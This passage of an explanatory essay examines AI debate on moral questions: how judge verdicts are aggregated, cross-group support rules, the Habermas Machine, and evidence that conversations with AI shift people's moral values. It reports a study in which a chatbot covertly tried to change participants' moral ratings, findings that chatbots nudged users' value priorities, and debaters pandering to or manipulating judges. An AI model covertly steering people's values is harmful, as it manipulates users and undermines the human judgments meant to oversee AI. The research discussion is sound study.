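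Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives judges a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 supporters of the market claimed to prefer a ban to the fixed payment, the fixed payment's average would drop to 40% and the market would win. Unconnected judges would find this hard to coordinate, but an organised campaign might manage it.

Pooled comparisons also lose information about how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Training on the users' comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out, which slightly benefits the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover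 the average benefit from comparisons alone. But counting strength of feeling can give control to the people with the most extreme preferences.

### Requiring support across groups

The simplest rewards don't depend on which judges support an answer. Suppose a panel has a group of 60 people and a group of 40 with a different outlook, and each of two answers has 58 supporters across the two groups.

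| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Support in the group of 60 | 90% | 60% |
| Support in the group of 40 | 10% | 55% |
| Majority reward (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) | 1 | 1 |
| Vote share | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Support in the less favourable group | 0.10 | 0.55 |

Majority reward and vote share give the two answers the same score. Only a cross-group rule, which requires support from both groups, distinguishes an answer that most people in each group accept from one that the larger group imposes on the smaller.

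These rules also encourage different arguments. Once a debater can count on 58 votes, a majority reward gives it no reason to seek more. Under vote share, each additional supporter adds 0.01 to the reward, whichever group they belong to. If the reward is support in the less favourable group, a debater arguing for answer A gains nothing from another supporter in the group of 60 but gains 0.025 from one in the group of 40. Under this rule, the debater has to address the people who disagree with it, though it may pander to them rather than find better reasons.

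A cross-group rule needs a fairly large panel. With only four judges from the smaller group, one person's vote changes that group's measured support by 25 percentage points. The result also depends on how the groups are defined. An answer about euthanasia might have support on both left and right but divide religious people from everyone else. Every group the developer recognises, however small, gains something close to a veto.

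Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to posts, infers the division from people's ratings. Its algorithm resembles the persuasion model that Kornilova and colleagues used for debate.org. It explains each rating by how generous the rater is, how well the note's slant fits the rater's outlook, and how helpful people find the note after accounting for the other two. Only notes that score highly on the last measure appear. If 90% of one side and 10% of the other like a note, the algorithm attributes most of its support to slant.

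Most notes make factual claims, and people with opposite biases are less likely to make the same mistake, so agreement between opponents is some evidence that a note is accurate. On moral questions, agreement across groups mainly shows that people can accept an answer. Groups that disagree about almost everything else may share a blind spot. For example, meat-eaters on the left and right could agree about factory farming without giving the animals' interests any weight.

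The Habermas Machine is designed to find an answer with wide support instead of choosing between two debaters' answers. Tessler and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of a small group each write an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings with a voting method that can pick a winner even when majority preferences form a cycle, and shows members the winning statement. They criticise it, and the system writes a revised version.

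The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and group members' views tended to move closer together. Successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position. Their popularity doesn't show that they were morally better. The system also relies on predictions of what each person would accept, and these could fail in the same ways as other simulated judges, although here the real people can object.

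### Reporting the split

A developer could also have the AI report the panel's split without naming a winner. If asked about kidney sales, the AI would say that 58% of the panel supported payment, including 90% of one group and 10% of the other, and describe the considerations they disagreed on. This would leave the decision to people, as would Irving and Askell's suggestion that an AI should sometimes hold off.

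Training can preserve some of this information even when nobody records who gave each verdict. Siththaranjan and colleagues modified the usual training method to learn a range of scores for each answer instead of one. They tested it on data in which some people had compared chatbot replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, with no labels showing which standard was used. Differences between the replies explained 53% of the variation in scores for the combined data, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data. The lower figure shows that the combined data contain conflicting standards, but not what those standards are.

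The same method can favour answers that few people strongly dislike. When Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked replies by the low end of their score range instead of by their average score, a harmful reply ranked above a safe one in 13.4% of test cases, compared with 25.1% under standard training. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. On moral questions, such a rule would resemble a cross-group requirement without having to define the groups.

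Debaters still need a reward if no one wins. Developers could reward an AI for predicting the panel's split, with a penalty equal to the squared error. If 58% of judges support payment, the penalty would be 0.0004 for a prediction of 60% and 0.1764 for a prediction of 100%. This would discourage false certainty, but it would also train the AI to forecast opinion instead of looking for better arguments.

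A reported split is also only as reliable as the panel that produced it, and it can make a settled question look open. If 95 of 100 judges condemn slavery, an answer that gives both sides equal space misrepresents the panel. Reporting the numbers helps, but the AI still has to decide what to do when someone asks it to act.

### Bland answers and the status quo

Rules that demand broad support can reward an AI for saying very little. The answer "Thoughtful people disagree about kidney sales" might win support from 85% of one group and 80% of the other, and beat every answer that commits to a policy. Developers could reduce this problem by allowing only answers that recommend a specific action, or by asking judges to rate how informative each answer is. The Habermas Machine gives some reason for optimism, since people rated its statements clearer and more informative than those of the human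 mediators.

The bias towards existing arrangements is harder to remove. If answer A is to allow payment, the cross-group rule rejects it because only 10% of the smaller group agrees. The current ban then stays in place, although only 42% of the panel supports it. A rule that required slaveholders' consent would have protected slavery in the same way. One remedy is to hold the status quo to the same standard as any other answer. The ban also fails that standard because only 10% of the larger group supports it, so the AI should report the split instead of endorsing the current law.

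Robinson proposes choosing between methods according to moral risk, meaning the chance of making a moral mistake and how bad it would be. On that view, different questions may call for different aggregation rules. If a wrong decision would permanently harm the smaller group, requiring its support is a sensible precaution. If delay is harmful, as when patients die waiting for a kidney, giving that group a veto could do more harm than an occasional mistake by the majority.

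## Does judging debates change what people value?

Every aggregation rule takes the judges' values as given, but a judge who hears arguments about what matters in hundreds of moral debates may come to weigh those things differently. Suppose Ben votes against kidney sales in January, judges 300 debates, and votes for them in June. That could be value drift, but several other changes would produce the same vote.

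### Four changes that look alike

Ben may have changed his opinion on this one question, perhaps because a debater convinced him that selling a kidney is like taking payment to join a risky medical trial, which he already accepts. He may have learned new facts, for example that payment attracts more donors than he had thought. He may have become a more skilled judge, who no longer gives a debater credit for making the same point three times. Unlike these changes, it would be value drift if he now gave more weight to liberty and less to concerns about selling the body.

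His vote on kidney sales can't separate these changes, so an experimenter would need other tests before and after the run of debates. This is what each change should do to the results, if it happens alone:

| Change in Ben | Questions of fact | Debates with known answers | New moral choices with the facts stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| New opinion on kidney sales | Same answers | Same accuracy | Same weights |
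| New factual beliefs | Different answers | Same accuracy on other topics | Same weights |
| Greater skill | Same answers | Higher accuracy | Same relative weights, fewer erratic choices |
| New value weights | Same answers | Same accuracy | Different relative weights |

The choices in the last column are the most useful. Two projects have used them to study a different kidney question, which is who should receive a donated one: Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, and Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*. Participants chose between two invented patients, A and B, described by features such as the years of life each would gain, their dependants and their past drinking. The researchers then estimated how much each feature F counted for a participant:

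ln(P(A) / P(B)) = Σ β_F (A_F − B_F),

where P(A) is the chance of choosing patient A, A_F and B_F are the patients' values on the feature, and β_F is its weight. This is close to the scoring model for Ana and Ben, except that the experimenter sets the facts. Someone who doubts the figures on lives saved can't easily bring that doubt into a choice where the description says that one patient will gain 20 years and the other 10.

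The equation also helps separate skill from drift. If Ben only became less erratic, all his estimated weights would grow by the same factor. For example, his weights on lives saved and liberty might double from 0.5 to 1, and those on exploitation and sale of the body from 1 to 2. Liberty would still count half as much as sale of the body. If he instead drifted halfway to Ana's values, his original weights would become 0.75 for lives saved, exploitation and liberty, and 0.6 for sale of the body, so liberty would count more than sale of the body.

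Real changes will often be mixed. For example, a judge who learns to notice exploitation she used to overlook has become more skilled, and her estimated weights will change too.

### How much people change without any debate

People sometimes answer the same moral question differently on different days, even when nobody argues with them. Boerstler and colleagues asked people to choose between the same pairs of patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Across their two studies, people departed from their usual answer on controversial pairs about 10% to 18% of the time. In one of the studies, they did so about 1% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed. Keswani and colleagues followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found that answers changed at average rates of 6% to 20%, and more often when the choice was harder.

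Some changed votes are therefore inevitable in any long run of debates, especially from judges like Carla, whose scores are close to zero.

Keswani and colleagues also estimated a separate set of weights for each person in each session. A person's weights tended to agree less the further apart two sessions were, but the link was weak (a correlation of −0.12). Many participants came to rely more on the feature they already considered most important. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or may have worked out what they really thought. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from people's choices alone and also need their reasons. A debate experiment would need a comparison group that made the same choices on the same days without judging any debates. Otherwise, researchers might attribute to the debates a change caused by answering the questions repeatedly.

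People who rate AI answers aren't very consistent either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten annotators compared the same pairs of chatbot replies twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in 74% of those where their first preference had been strong. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that earlier research on annotation has mostly studied differences between raters, and proposes an audit to detect changes in a rater's state as they work.

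### A chatbot that argues for one side

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that AI can shift moral judgments for more than a few minutes. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated eight short scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one scenario, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scenario again.

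For four of the scenarios, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to change the rating without admitting it. If the participant's rating was above 5, it argued for leniency, and if the rating was below 5, it argued for a stricter view. For the other four, the control condition, a chatbot discussed something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. After 14 to 16 days, 47 participants rated all the scenarios once more. Their average ratings were:

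| Condition | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The effects are large by the usual standard, Cohen's d, which compares a change with the spread of the ratings. Just after the conversation, d was 1.58 for the stricter direction and 0.83 for leniency. Two weeks later, it was above 2 for the stricter direction (2.07 in the paper's abstract and 2.27 in its results) and 1.05 for leniency. The stricter figures are high partly because they include only scenarios that people had rated below 5, which leaves little spread. On the rating scale, people moved by about one and a quarter points in one direction and half a point in the other.

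Participants found the chatbot that tried to persuade them no more convincing than the one that talked about pets. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that people didn't notice the attempt.

The evidence for an immediate effect is convincing, but the lasting effect is less certain. Very high and very low ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer again. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle too, so this drift could be mistaken for persuasion. It doesn't explain the immediate effect, because control ratings that started on the same side of 5 hardly moved over five minutes. By the follow-up two weeks later, however, control ratings that started above 5 had fallen significantly without any persuasion. Teng and colleagues tested the immediate change and the later change separately and concluded that the persuasion had lasted. A more direct test would compare the total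 change over the two weeks with the change in control ratings that started on the same side. Their suggestion that the effect grew stronger has little support, since ratings just after the conversation and two weeks later did not differ significantly.

The cause of the change is also unclear, because participants in the persuasion condition spent five minutes thinking about the manager while the control group thought about pets. Careful thought might moderate an extreme rating even if the chatbot took no side.

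Despite the paper's title, the experiment measured participants' opinions on eight cases, not how much weight they gave to different values. The chatbot had instructions to make people more lenient by bringing up motives, pressure and whether the harm could be undone. A participant may then have imagined a manager with better excuses and judged that manager by the same values as before. Ratings of how much punishment people deserved shifted slightly at first, but two weeks later the overall difference from the control condition had disappeared.

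### A model that takes no side

In a debate, neither debater can simply steer the conversation, because the other will reply. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, ran an experiment closer to this situation. (This is a different Rahman from the one who led the COVID-19 experiment.) They asked 200 American adults to advise people with real dilemmas, such as choosing between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner prefers to live.

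In each of three rounds, participants read a new dilemma, wrote advice and filled in part of a standard values questionnaire, which asks people how much they resemble someone who cares about a particular thing. In the second round, 150 of them first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The models had instructions to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend an action, advocate a value or settle the question. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of considerations already in the dilemma. Nobody used AI in the third round.

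The researchers measured how much people valued more personal priorities (independence, pleasure, achievement and power) compared with tradition, security and concern for others. After the conversations, people had shifted towards the personal priorities by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the reading group had, on a scale from 1 to 6 (d = 0.37 to 0.51). All three models produced this shift, mainly because people rated achievement and power higher. Their ratings of concern for others barely fell.

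By the third round, the difference between the conversation groups and the reading group had almost disappeared. About a third of the gap closed because the reading group had also moved slightly towards personal values, and the rest because the conversation groups moved back. The shift faded within a session that typically lasted 29 minutes.

This experiment is a better guide to debate than the Hong Kong one, partly because the models presented considerations on both sides and left the decision to the participant, as a balanced debate should. The questionnaire also measured priorities separately from verdicts, because it had no questions about the dilemma. The result suggests that AI can change people's priorities for a while without arguing for a conclusion, probably through which considerations it raises and how long it discusses them.

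Unlike in a debate, the participants talked to only one model, and no opponent pointed out what it had neglected. A judge who only reads a finished transcript may have more in common with the reading group than with the people who chatted. Judges in the COVID-19 experiment could question the debaters, so they were somewhere in between. The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, and Rahman, Sadek and Desai can't say how much of the shift came from the extra time and effort.

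Changes in people's value priorities can last longer when an exercise openly targets those priorities. Rahman, Sadek and Desai cite a 30-minute exercise designed to make people value helping others more, and its effects were still detectable four weeks later. Debaters on moral questions also usually name values and give reasons to care about them.

### Ethics classes and appeals for charity

Philosophy classes offer evidence on whether moral argument between people changes their behaviour as well as their opinions. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) divided students at a Californian university into two groups. One group read an essay against eating factory-farmed meat and discussed the arguments on both sides for 50 minutes. The other did the same with an essay on giving to charity. Both groups could also watch a video supporting their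 essay's conclusion.

About a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. Receipts from campus restaurants also showed that, among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

The change seems to have been fairly narrow. The two groups gave similar answers to questions about sex outside a committed relationship and illegal music downloads, which is consistent with the students having changed their opinion on only one question. But those topics have little to do with suffering, so the students might have come to care more about suffering in general without it affecting these answers. Questions about animal experiments or zoos would have been a better test.

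The charity essay had the same format but didn't have the effect its author wanted. Students who read it were slightly less likely than the meat group to say they planned to avoid spending large amounts on luxuries. They may have resented the criticism, or realised how much they would have to give up.

In a second study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2021), the same students answered questions before and after the class. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%. It rose about as much in classes that watched a film about factory farms as in those that didn't. It also rose among students whose instructors said they ate meat, so neither graphic footage nor a vegetarian teacher was necessary. The questionnaire had no comparison group, but the purchase records did, and meat purchases fell only among students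 who took the class.

It is unclear how long such effects last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a study by Jalil and others in which economics students learned about meat's effects on the climate and health. The share of their purchases containing meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then returned to roughly its earlier level over the academic year.

Researchers have also tested philosophical arguments for giving money away, with mixed results. Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020) found in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* that one such argument raised donations about as much as a picture of a child in need. Researchers collected 90 arguments for *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* and first tested five they considered especially promising. People who read one of the five gave about $1 more of a possible $10 than people who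 read an unrelated text. Four experiments in *Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) compared arguments with a story about a child whom donations had helped, and the story worked better, according to Schwitzgebel's summary (2022). A larger donation could reflect a change in how much weight someone gives a value, but it could equally come from a new belief about what charities achieve or a feeling that soon passes.

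Deliberative polling, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, presents both sides of an issue, unlike a one-sided essay. A random sample of people answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefing papers, discuss the issue in moderated groups and question experts who disagree with each other. Then they answer the questionnaire again. Their support for particular policies often changes, but they learn facts as well as hearing moral arguments, so this doesn't show that anyone's values have changed. Organisers could check whether values had changed by adding choices with the facts stated, like those between kidney patients. A poll is also usually a single event, so its effects may differ from those on a debate judge, who might return every week.

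### Debaters who persuade themselves

Competitive debating provides stronger evidence about the effects of taking a side. The online appendix to *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) reports on 473 people at competitions that assigned debaters to sides at random. Before a debate began, those assigned to support the motion held factual beliefs about 7 points more favourable to it, on a 100-point scale, than those assigned to oppose it. They were also more confident that their side was the stronger one. When debaters at the online competitions answered the factual questions again on the second day, a gap of about 4 points remained.

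The debaters' attitudes changed less clearly than their beliefs. To measure attitudes, the experiment had debaters divide money between charities aligned with the two sides. Their assigned side made no significant difference to how they divided it before the debate, and a small but significant difference afterward. That difference was no longer significant when participants who had guessed the purpose of the study were left out. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that advocates come to believe claims that favor their side, but rather weak evidence that they come to want different things.

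Schwardmann and colleagues studied debaters who were assigned a side, while a judge has no assigned side to defend. But she might become an advocate for her verdict if she has to explain it in writing. The study estimates, under strong assumptions, that thinking of more arguments for one's own side accounts for only about 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and about 44% of the shift in confidence. If wanting to persuade others explains much of the rest, a judge who has to convince a supervisor that her verdict was right could also shift somewhat toward the side she chose, even though she has heard both sides equally.

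### Would the two sides cancel out?

Debate should change values less than one-sided persuasion does. If one debater urges Ben to care more about liberty and the other urges him to care more about exploitation, he may end up weighing the two about as he did before. An opponent can also expose misleading appeals, and this seems to have protected mainstream judges in the COVID-19 experiment.

But hearing the other side doesn't guarantee this. The students in the meat ethics classes discussed arguments on both sides and still moved a long way towards the essay's conclusion. After competitive debaters had listened to their opponents for a whole debate, the gap in their factual beliefs was still about 5 points.

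Both debaters may also push judges in the same direction if they share a blind spot, such as neglecting the sale of the body. The common shift across ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini suggests that using models from different companies wouldn't necessarily prevent this.

Whether a small imbalance matters depends on how many debates a person judges and how much of each change lasts. Suppose each debate permanently moves Carla's weight on liberty up or down by 0.01 at random. After 300 debates, her weight would typically have moved by about 0.17, because most of the changes cancel. If each debate instead permanently lowered her weight by 0.001, it would have fallen by 0.3 after 300 debates, enough to turn her narrow yes on kidney sales into a tie.

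If the changes fade, the result is very different. When a fraction r of any change survives until the next debate, a steady push of size t can never add up to more than

t / (1 − r).

If t = 0.001 and half of each change survives (r = 0.5), the total never exceeds 0.002, however many debates Carla judges. If 99% survives (r = 0.99), the total can approach 0.1. The changes in priorities that Rahman, Sadek and Desai measured faded within minutes, which suggests that r is low. The changes in case ratings in the Hong Kong experiment appeared to last two weeks, which suggests that r is high, but those changes may not have reflected changes in values.

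Repeated judging could make changes in values last longer. A judge who keeps comparing liberty with exploitation may settle on a rule of thumb, as some participants seem to have done when they chose between kidney patients. Justifying her verdicts might strengthen the rule, because she would keep rehearsing the same reasons. After talking to a model, the advice-givers reused some of its words and ideas in their own writing. But those who reused more didn't show detectably larger shifts in their priorities, so the role of rehearsal remains a guess.

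### No one has followed the judges

No published study appears to have measured debate judges' value weights before and after a series of debates. The two projects on kidney patients followed the same people for up to ten sessions, but nobody argued with them. The experiments in which people judged AI debates tested whether their verdicts were accurate, not whether their values changed.

A long study of judges is feasible. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults were assigned to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% of them finished. Some discussed personal and emotional topics, and others discussed British policy debates. The reported results cover how attached people became to the AI and how they saw it, not their moral values. A comparison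 group of about 1,500 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later. A study of judges could use a similar group to separate the effect of many debates from the effect of one.

The results also show why researchers can't estimate the effect of many sessions by multiplying the effect of one. Some participants talked with an AI designed to seek a friendly relationship with them, and others with one designed to avoid it. In the first conversation, people found the friendly AI more engaging by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had grown used to the friendly AI and partly because they had warmed to the other.

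## When is a change in a judge's values an improvement?

Suppose two new judges, Grace and Hana, both start in January with Carla's value weights and would narrowly vote to allow paid kidney donation. Over the year, each judges the same 300 moral debates. Grace starts with 150 in which the most memorable arguments concern personal freedom, then judges 150 in which the most memorable ones concern exploitation. Hana judges the two halves in the opposite order. By December, Hana firmly supports payment and Grace narrowly opposes it, but neither can find a mistake in the other's reasoning.

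If this happened to real judges, a developer who trained AI on their verdicts would have to decide whether Grace's new values, Hana's new values or the ones they shared in January should count.

### How the order could matter

The order of debates can affect a judge's final weights if changes fade. If every debate instead added a fixed, permanent amount, the total would be the same in any order. Suppose each debate about freedom raises a judge's weight on liberty by 0.006, each debate about exploitation lowers it by 0.006, and 99% of any change survives until the next debate. The more recent half of the debates then has a larger effect on the final weight. Hana's weight on liberty rises from 0.75 to about 1.11 and Grace's falls to about 0.39, so their scores on kidney sales are +0.66 and −0.06. If both then judged another 300 debates in the same order as each other, only about 5% of the gap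 between them would remain.

Order can also matter because people interpret new cases in light of old ones. A judge who has already accepted that adults may do as they like with their own bodies may treat each later case of exploitation as an exception, while a judge who met those cases first may never accept the principle. This kind of difference between judges could last much longer.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that the order of moral puzzles affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), they looked for conditions that would reduce this effect. They asked 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics to rate actions from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The actions were diverting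 a runaway boxcar, as in the Switch case, and pushing or dropping someone in front of it, much as in Footbridge.

Participants gave the diversion an average rating of 3.2 when they saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second. Ratings of pushing changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. People seem to have adjusted their view of the diversion to fit what they had just said about pushing. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave both actions the same rating when the diversion came first, compared with 56% when it came second.

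Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the rest, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these cases or had held a stable opinion about them beforehand, though the estimates for these smaller groups are less precise.

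These ratings came minutes apart, so they don't show that anyone's values changed permanently. The evidence that order affects general principles is mixed. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers who saw the diversion first later agreed that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect, compared with 46% of those who saw it second. In the 2015 study the figures were 59% and 62%, so the earlier effect did not replicate. Order clearly influences verdicts on some cases, but it may not influence the principles people draw from them.

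### Approval before and after

The fact that a judge would have approved of a change beforehand is a poor reason to call it an improvement. In January, Grace and Hana both narrowly favoured payment, so they might have preferred Hana's December values, which support the same verdict more strongly. But a slaveholder would have disapproved of becoming an abolitionist, and we don't think he should have kept his old values for that reason.

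A judge's earlier self may also lack the experience to decide whether a change is an improvement. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach people things they could not have known beforehand and change what they care about. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites her work as a reason not to anchor people to their current values, since this could prevent such experiences. Judging debates is much less momentous than having a child, but a judge who spends a month on testimony from kidney sellers may still come to understand something she could not have learned from any summary at the start.

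Asking people afterwards whether they approve of the change doesn't show whether it was an improvement either. Grace and Hana will both approve, because people evaluate a change in their values by the values they now hold. Successful indoctrination would therefore pass this test as easily as a good education.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster described a subtler problem, which he called adaptive preferences. These are wants that adjust to what is available without the person noticing, as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have. Suppose a judge favors a fixed state payment for kidneys, but no debater ever defends it. She may gradually stop wanting it and feel content to choose between an open market and a ban. Her contentment wouldn't show that the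 fixed payment was a bad idea.

Another philosopher, Richard Pettigrew, argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that a person should decide by combining the values of her past, present and future selves, with a weight for each. Suppose Grace counts only her January and December selves, equally, and treats their scores as comparable. She gets (0.30 − 0.06) / 2 = +0.12 and votes yes. She would vote no only if she gave her December self about five times as much weight as her January self. The method gives Grace a way to choose while her values are changing, but not a way to judge which self is wiser. She still has to set the weights, and she could give some weight to a self with terrible values.

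### How the change came about

We could assess a change in a judge's values by how it happened, rather than by comparing the old values with the new ones. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that value change can be legitimate or illegitimate, and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence how people's values develop. How far the person directed the process seems relevant, as does whether she could have slowed, stopped or reversed it. For example, a man who gives up meat after a year of reading about farming has changed legitimately, but the same change would be illegitimate if a sect had deprived him of sleep until he made it.

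By this standard, Grace's and Hana's changes are equally legitimate. Each could reread transcripts, take a break or resign, and nobody threatened them. But neither chose the order of the debates, or would normally think it a good reason to care more about liberty. If each learned how the other's views had changed, both should become less confident, though neither would know from this which way to move.

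The process test is more useful if someone chose the order for its effects. Suppose the developer tried several schedules and kept the one that produced the most votes for payment. Hana's change would then look like manipulation, even if a random schedule could have given her the same weights.

A debater that finds the argument Hana is most receptive to is a harder case. It may be helping her see something she cares about, or it may be exploiting a weakness. One warning sign is that the same technique could persuade her of the opposite conclusion just as easily, because then its success can't depend on the merits of either conclusion. But this sign isn't conclusive. People come to love the language they grew up speaking, and would have come to love another in the same way, yet we don't usually think anything is wrong with that.

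### Criticism and other routes

We might also trust a change in values if it survives criticism. Rawls wanted moral reflection to start from considered judgments, which people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he treated even firm convictions as "provisional fixed points" and accepted that reflection could radically change someone's sense of justice. Philosophers disagree about whether to give a person's initial judgments slight priority over later ones. On either view, a change in Grace's values isn't suspicious just because it is large.

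She should test her new values against the best objections, including Hana's. If the gap between them comes from fading, more debates would close it, and at least one of their December positions would not survive. But if they answered every objection and still disagreed, they would have reached different equilibria, and the test couldn't show which was better. A dogmatist's values also survive criticism, because she ignores it. The philosophers' results suggest that a judge's report that her opinion is stable isn't enough.

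A more demanding test is whether a judge would have reached the same values if the order of the debates and the debaters had been different. Suppose 100 people start with Carla's weights and each judge the debates in a different order, with debaters from several developers. If 95 of them come to care more about exploitation, that change probably doesn't depend much on the order. If only half come to share Grace's opposition to payment, there is less reason to count that opposition as something they learned.

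In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) proposed using agreement of this kind to decide what a very powerful AI should aim at. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed together. It would act where those imagined wishes agreed. Yudkowsky called it "spread" when a person's imagined wishes are unpredictable, and he wanted the AI to leave options open when humanity's future choices are hard to predict. Kidney sales would be a case of spread for judges who start out like Grace and Hana.

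He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. The harder it would be to explain an imagined wish to the actual person, the more reluctant the AI should be to promote it. If the values Grace would hold after another 3,000 debates would baffle her today, they might be a reason for caution, but only a weak reason to pursue a new goal now.

Agreement between routes is less reassuring if they share a bias. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini seemed to share one, since all three shifted advice-givers' priorities in the same direction. Someone also has to decide which routes count, because some clearly shouldn't, such as the sect that deprives people of sleep.

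This choice is a problem for any theory that defines good values as those an improved version of a person would hold. Giving the person more information corrects factual mistakes, but Grace and Hana may already agree on the facts. The person's current attitudes could determine what counts as an improvement, but she may be divided or mistaken about that too. If her improved self decides, the definition is circular, and almost any process could count as an improvement because people often endorse whatever changed their values.

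Grace may eventually have to choose what to care about, because there may be no single better version of herself whose answer she could discover. Some results would still be better than others. If no acceptable way of changing her January values would make her indifferent to suffering, she would have strong grounds for rejecting a process that did.

### Is the case for debate circular?

If debates help to form the values that judges use, the case for trusting their verdicts may be circular. The argument has five steps:

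1. A verdict on a contested moral question has authority only because it reflects the judge's considered values.
2. Debates partly produce those considered values.
3. So debate partly produces the standard that gives its verdicts authority.
4. A method gets no independent support from a standard that it produced.
5. So, to that extent, the judge's considered values can't justify the use of debate.

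Step 1 follows the definition of alignment in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, which refers to the answer a person would give at reflective equilibrium. People who believe in moral truths that don't depend on anyone's values could reject Step 1, but they would need another way to tell whether a verdict is right. Someone who sees voting as a fair way to settle disagreements could also reject it, because a fair vote can have authority even if the voters' values are mistaken.

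Step 2 is partly an empirical claim, and researchers haven't shown that long runs of debates change judges' values. But supporters of debate can't easily dismiss the step, since they hope debate will bring judges closer to their considered views. They could reply that debate reveals values the judge already had. The case of Grace and Hana makes this harder to believe, because if the same debates could lead the same person to opposite views depending on their order, they can't simply have revealed the view she already held.

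Step 4 resembles a rule that the philosopher Norman Daniels proposed for reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted a person's broader theories to support her moral principles on grounds partly independent of the judgments those principles fit. Otherwise the theories add no support beyond what the judgments already gave. Similarly, if Hana approves of the debates only because they taught her to, her approval gives no further reason to think they improved her values.

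The obvious reply is that all moral learning is circular in this way. Children learn about fairness from their parents and later judge their parents by it, and a student may judge an ethics class by what she learned in it. Everyone's values come from some influence, so if this circularity discredited debate, it would also discredit the values that Grace and Hana had in January. Most philosophers who use reflective equilibrium accept that moral beliefs can support one another without an unquestionable foundation.

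This reply shows that circularity alone isn't fatal, but it relies too much on comparing debaters to parents and teachers. Training rewards a debater for winning, whether or not the judge learns anything. If a teacher's pay depended entirely on whether students agreed with him at the end of each lesson, and he could try thousands of variations and keep the ones that worked, their agreement would be poor evidence that he had taught them well. The concern would be even greater if his lessons also changed their idea of good teaching.

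Debate gives a judge some protection that a single teacher doesn't, because each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes. If the debaters are copies of one network, and each is equally likely to argue either side, each wins half of its debates on average whatever the judge values, so lasting changes in the judge's values can't raise its overall win rate. An AI adviser working alone could gain by making the judge easier to please.

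Still, a debater can win a debate by changing how much weight the judge gives to different values, and the change may last even though training doesn't reward debaters for making it last. If the change comes from a blind spot that both debaters share, neither has a reason to correct it. To get independent support for the claim that the change is an improvement, developers would have to consult people or standards that the debates haven't influenced.

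### What should AI aim at when people change?

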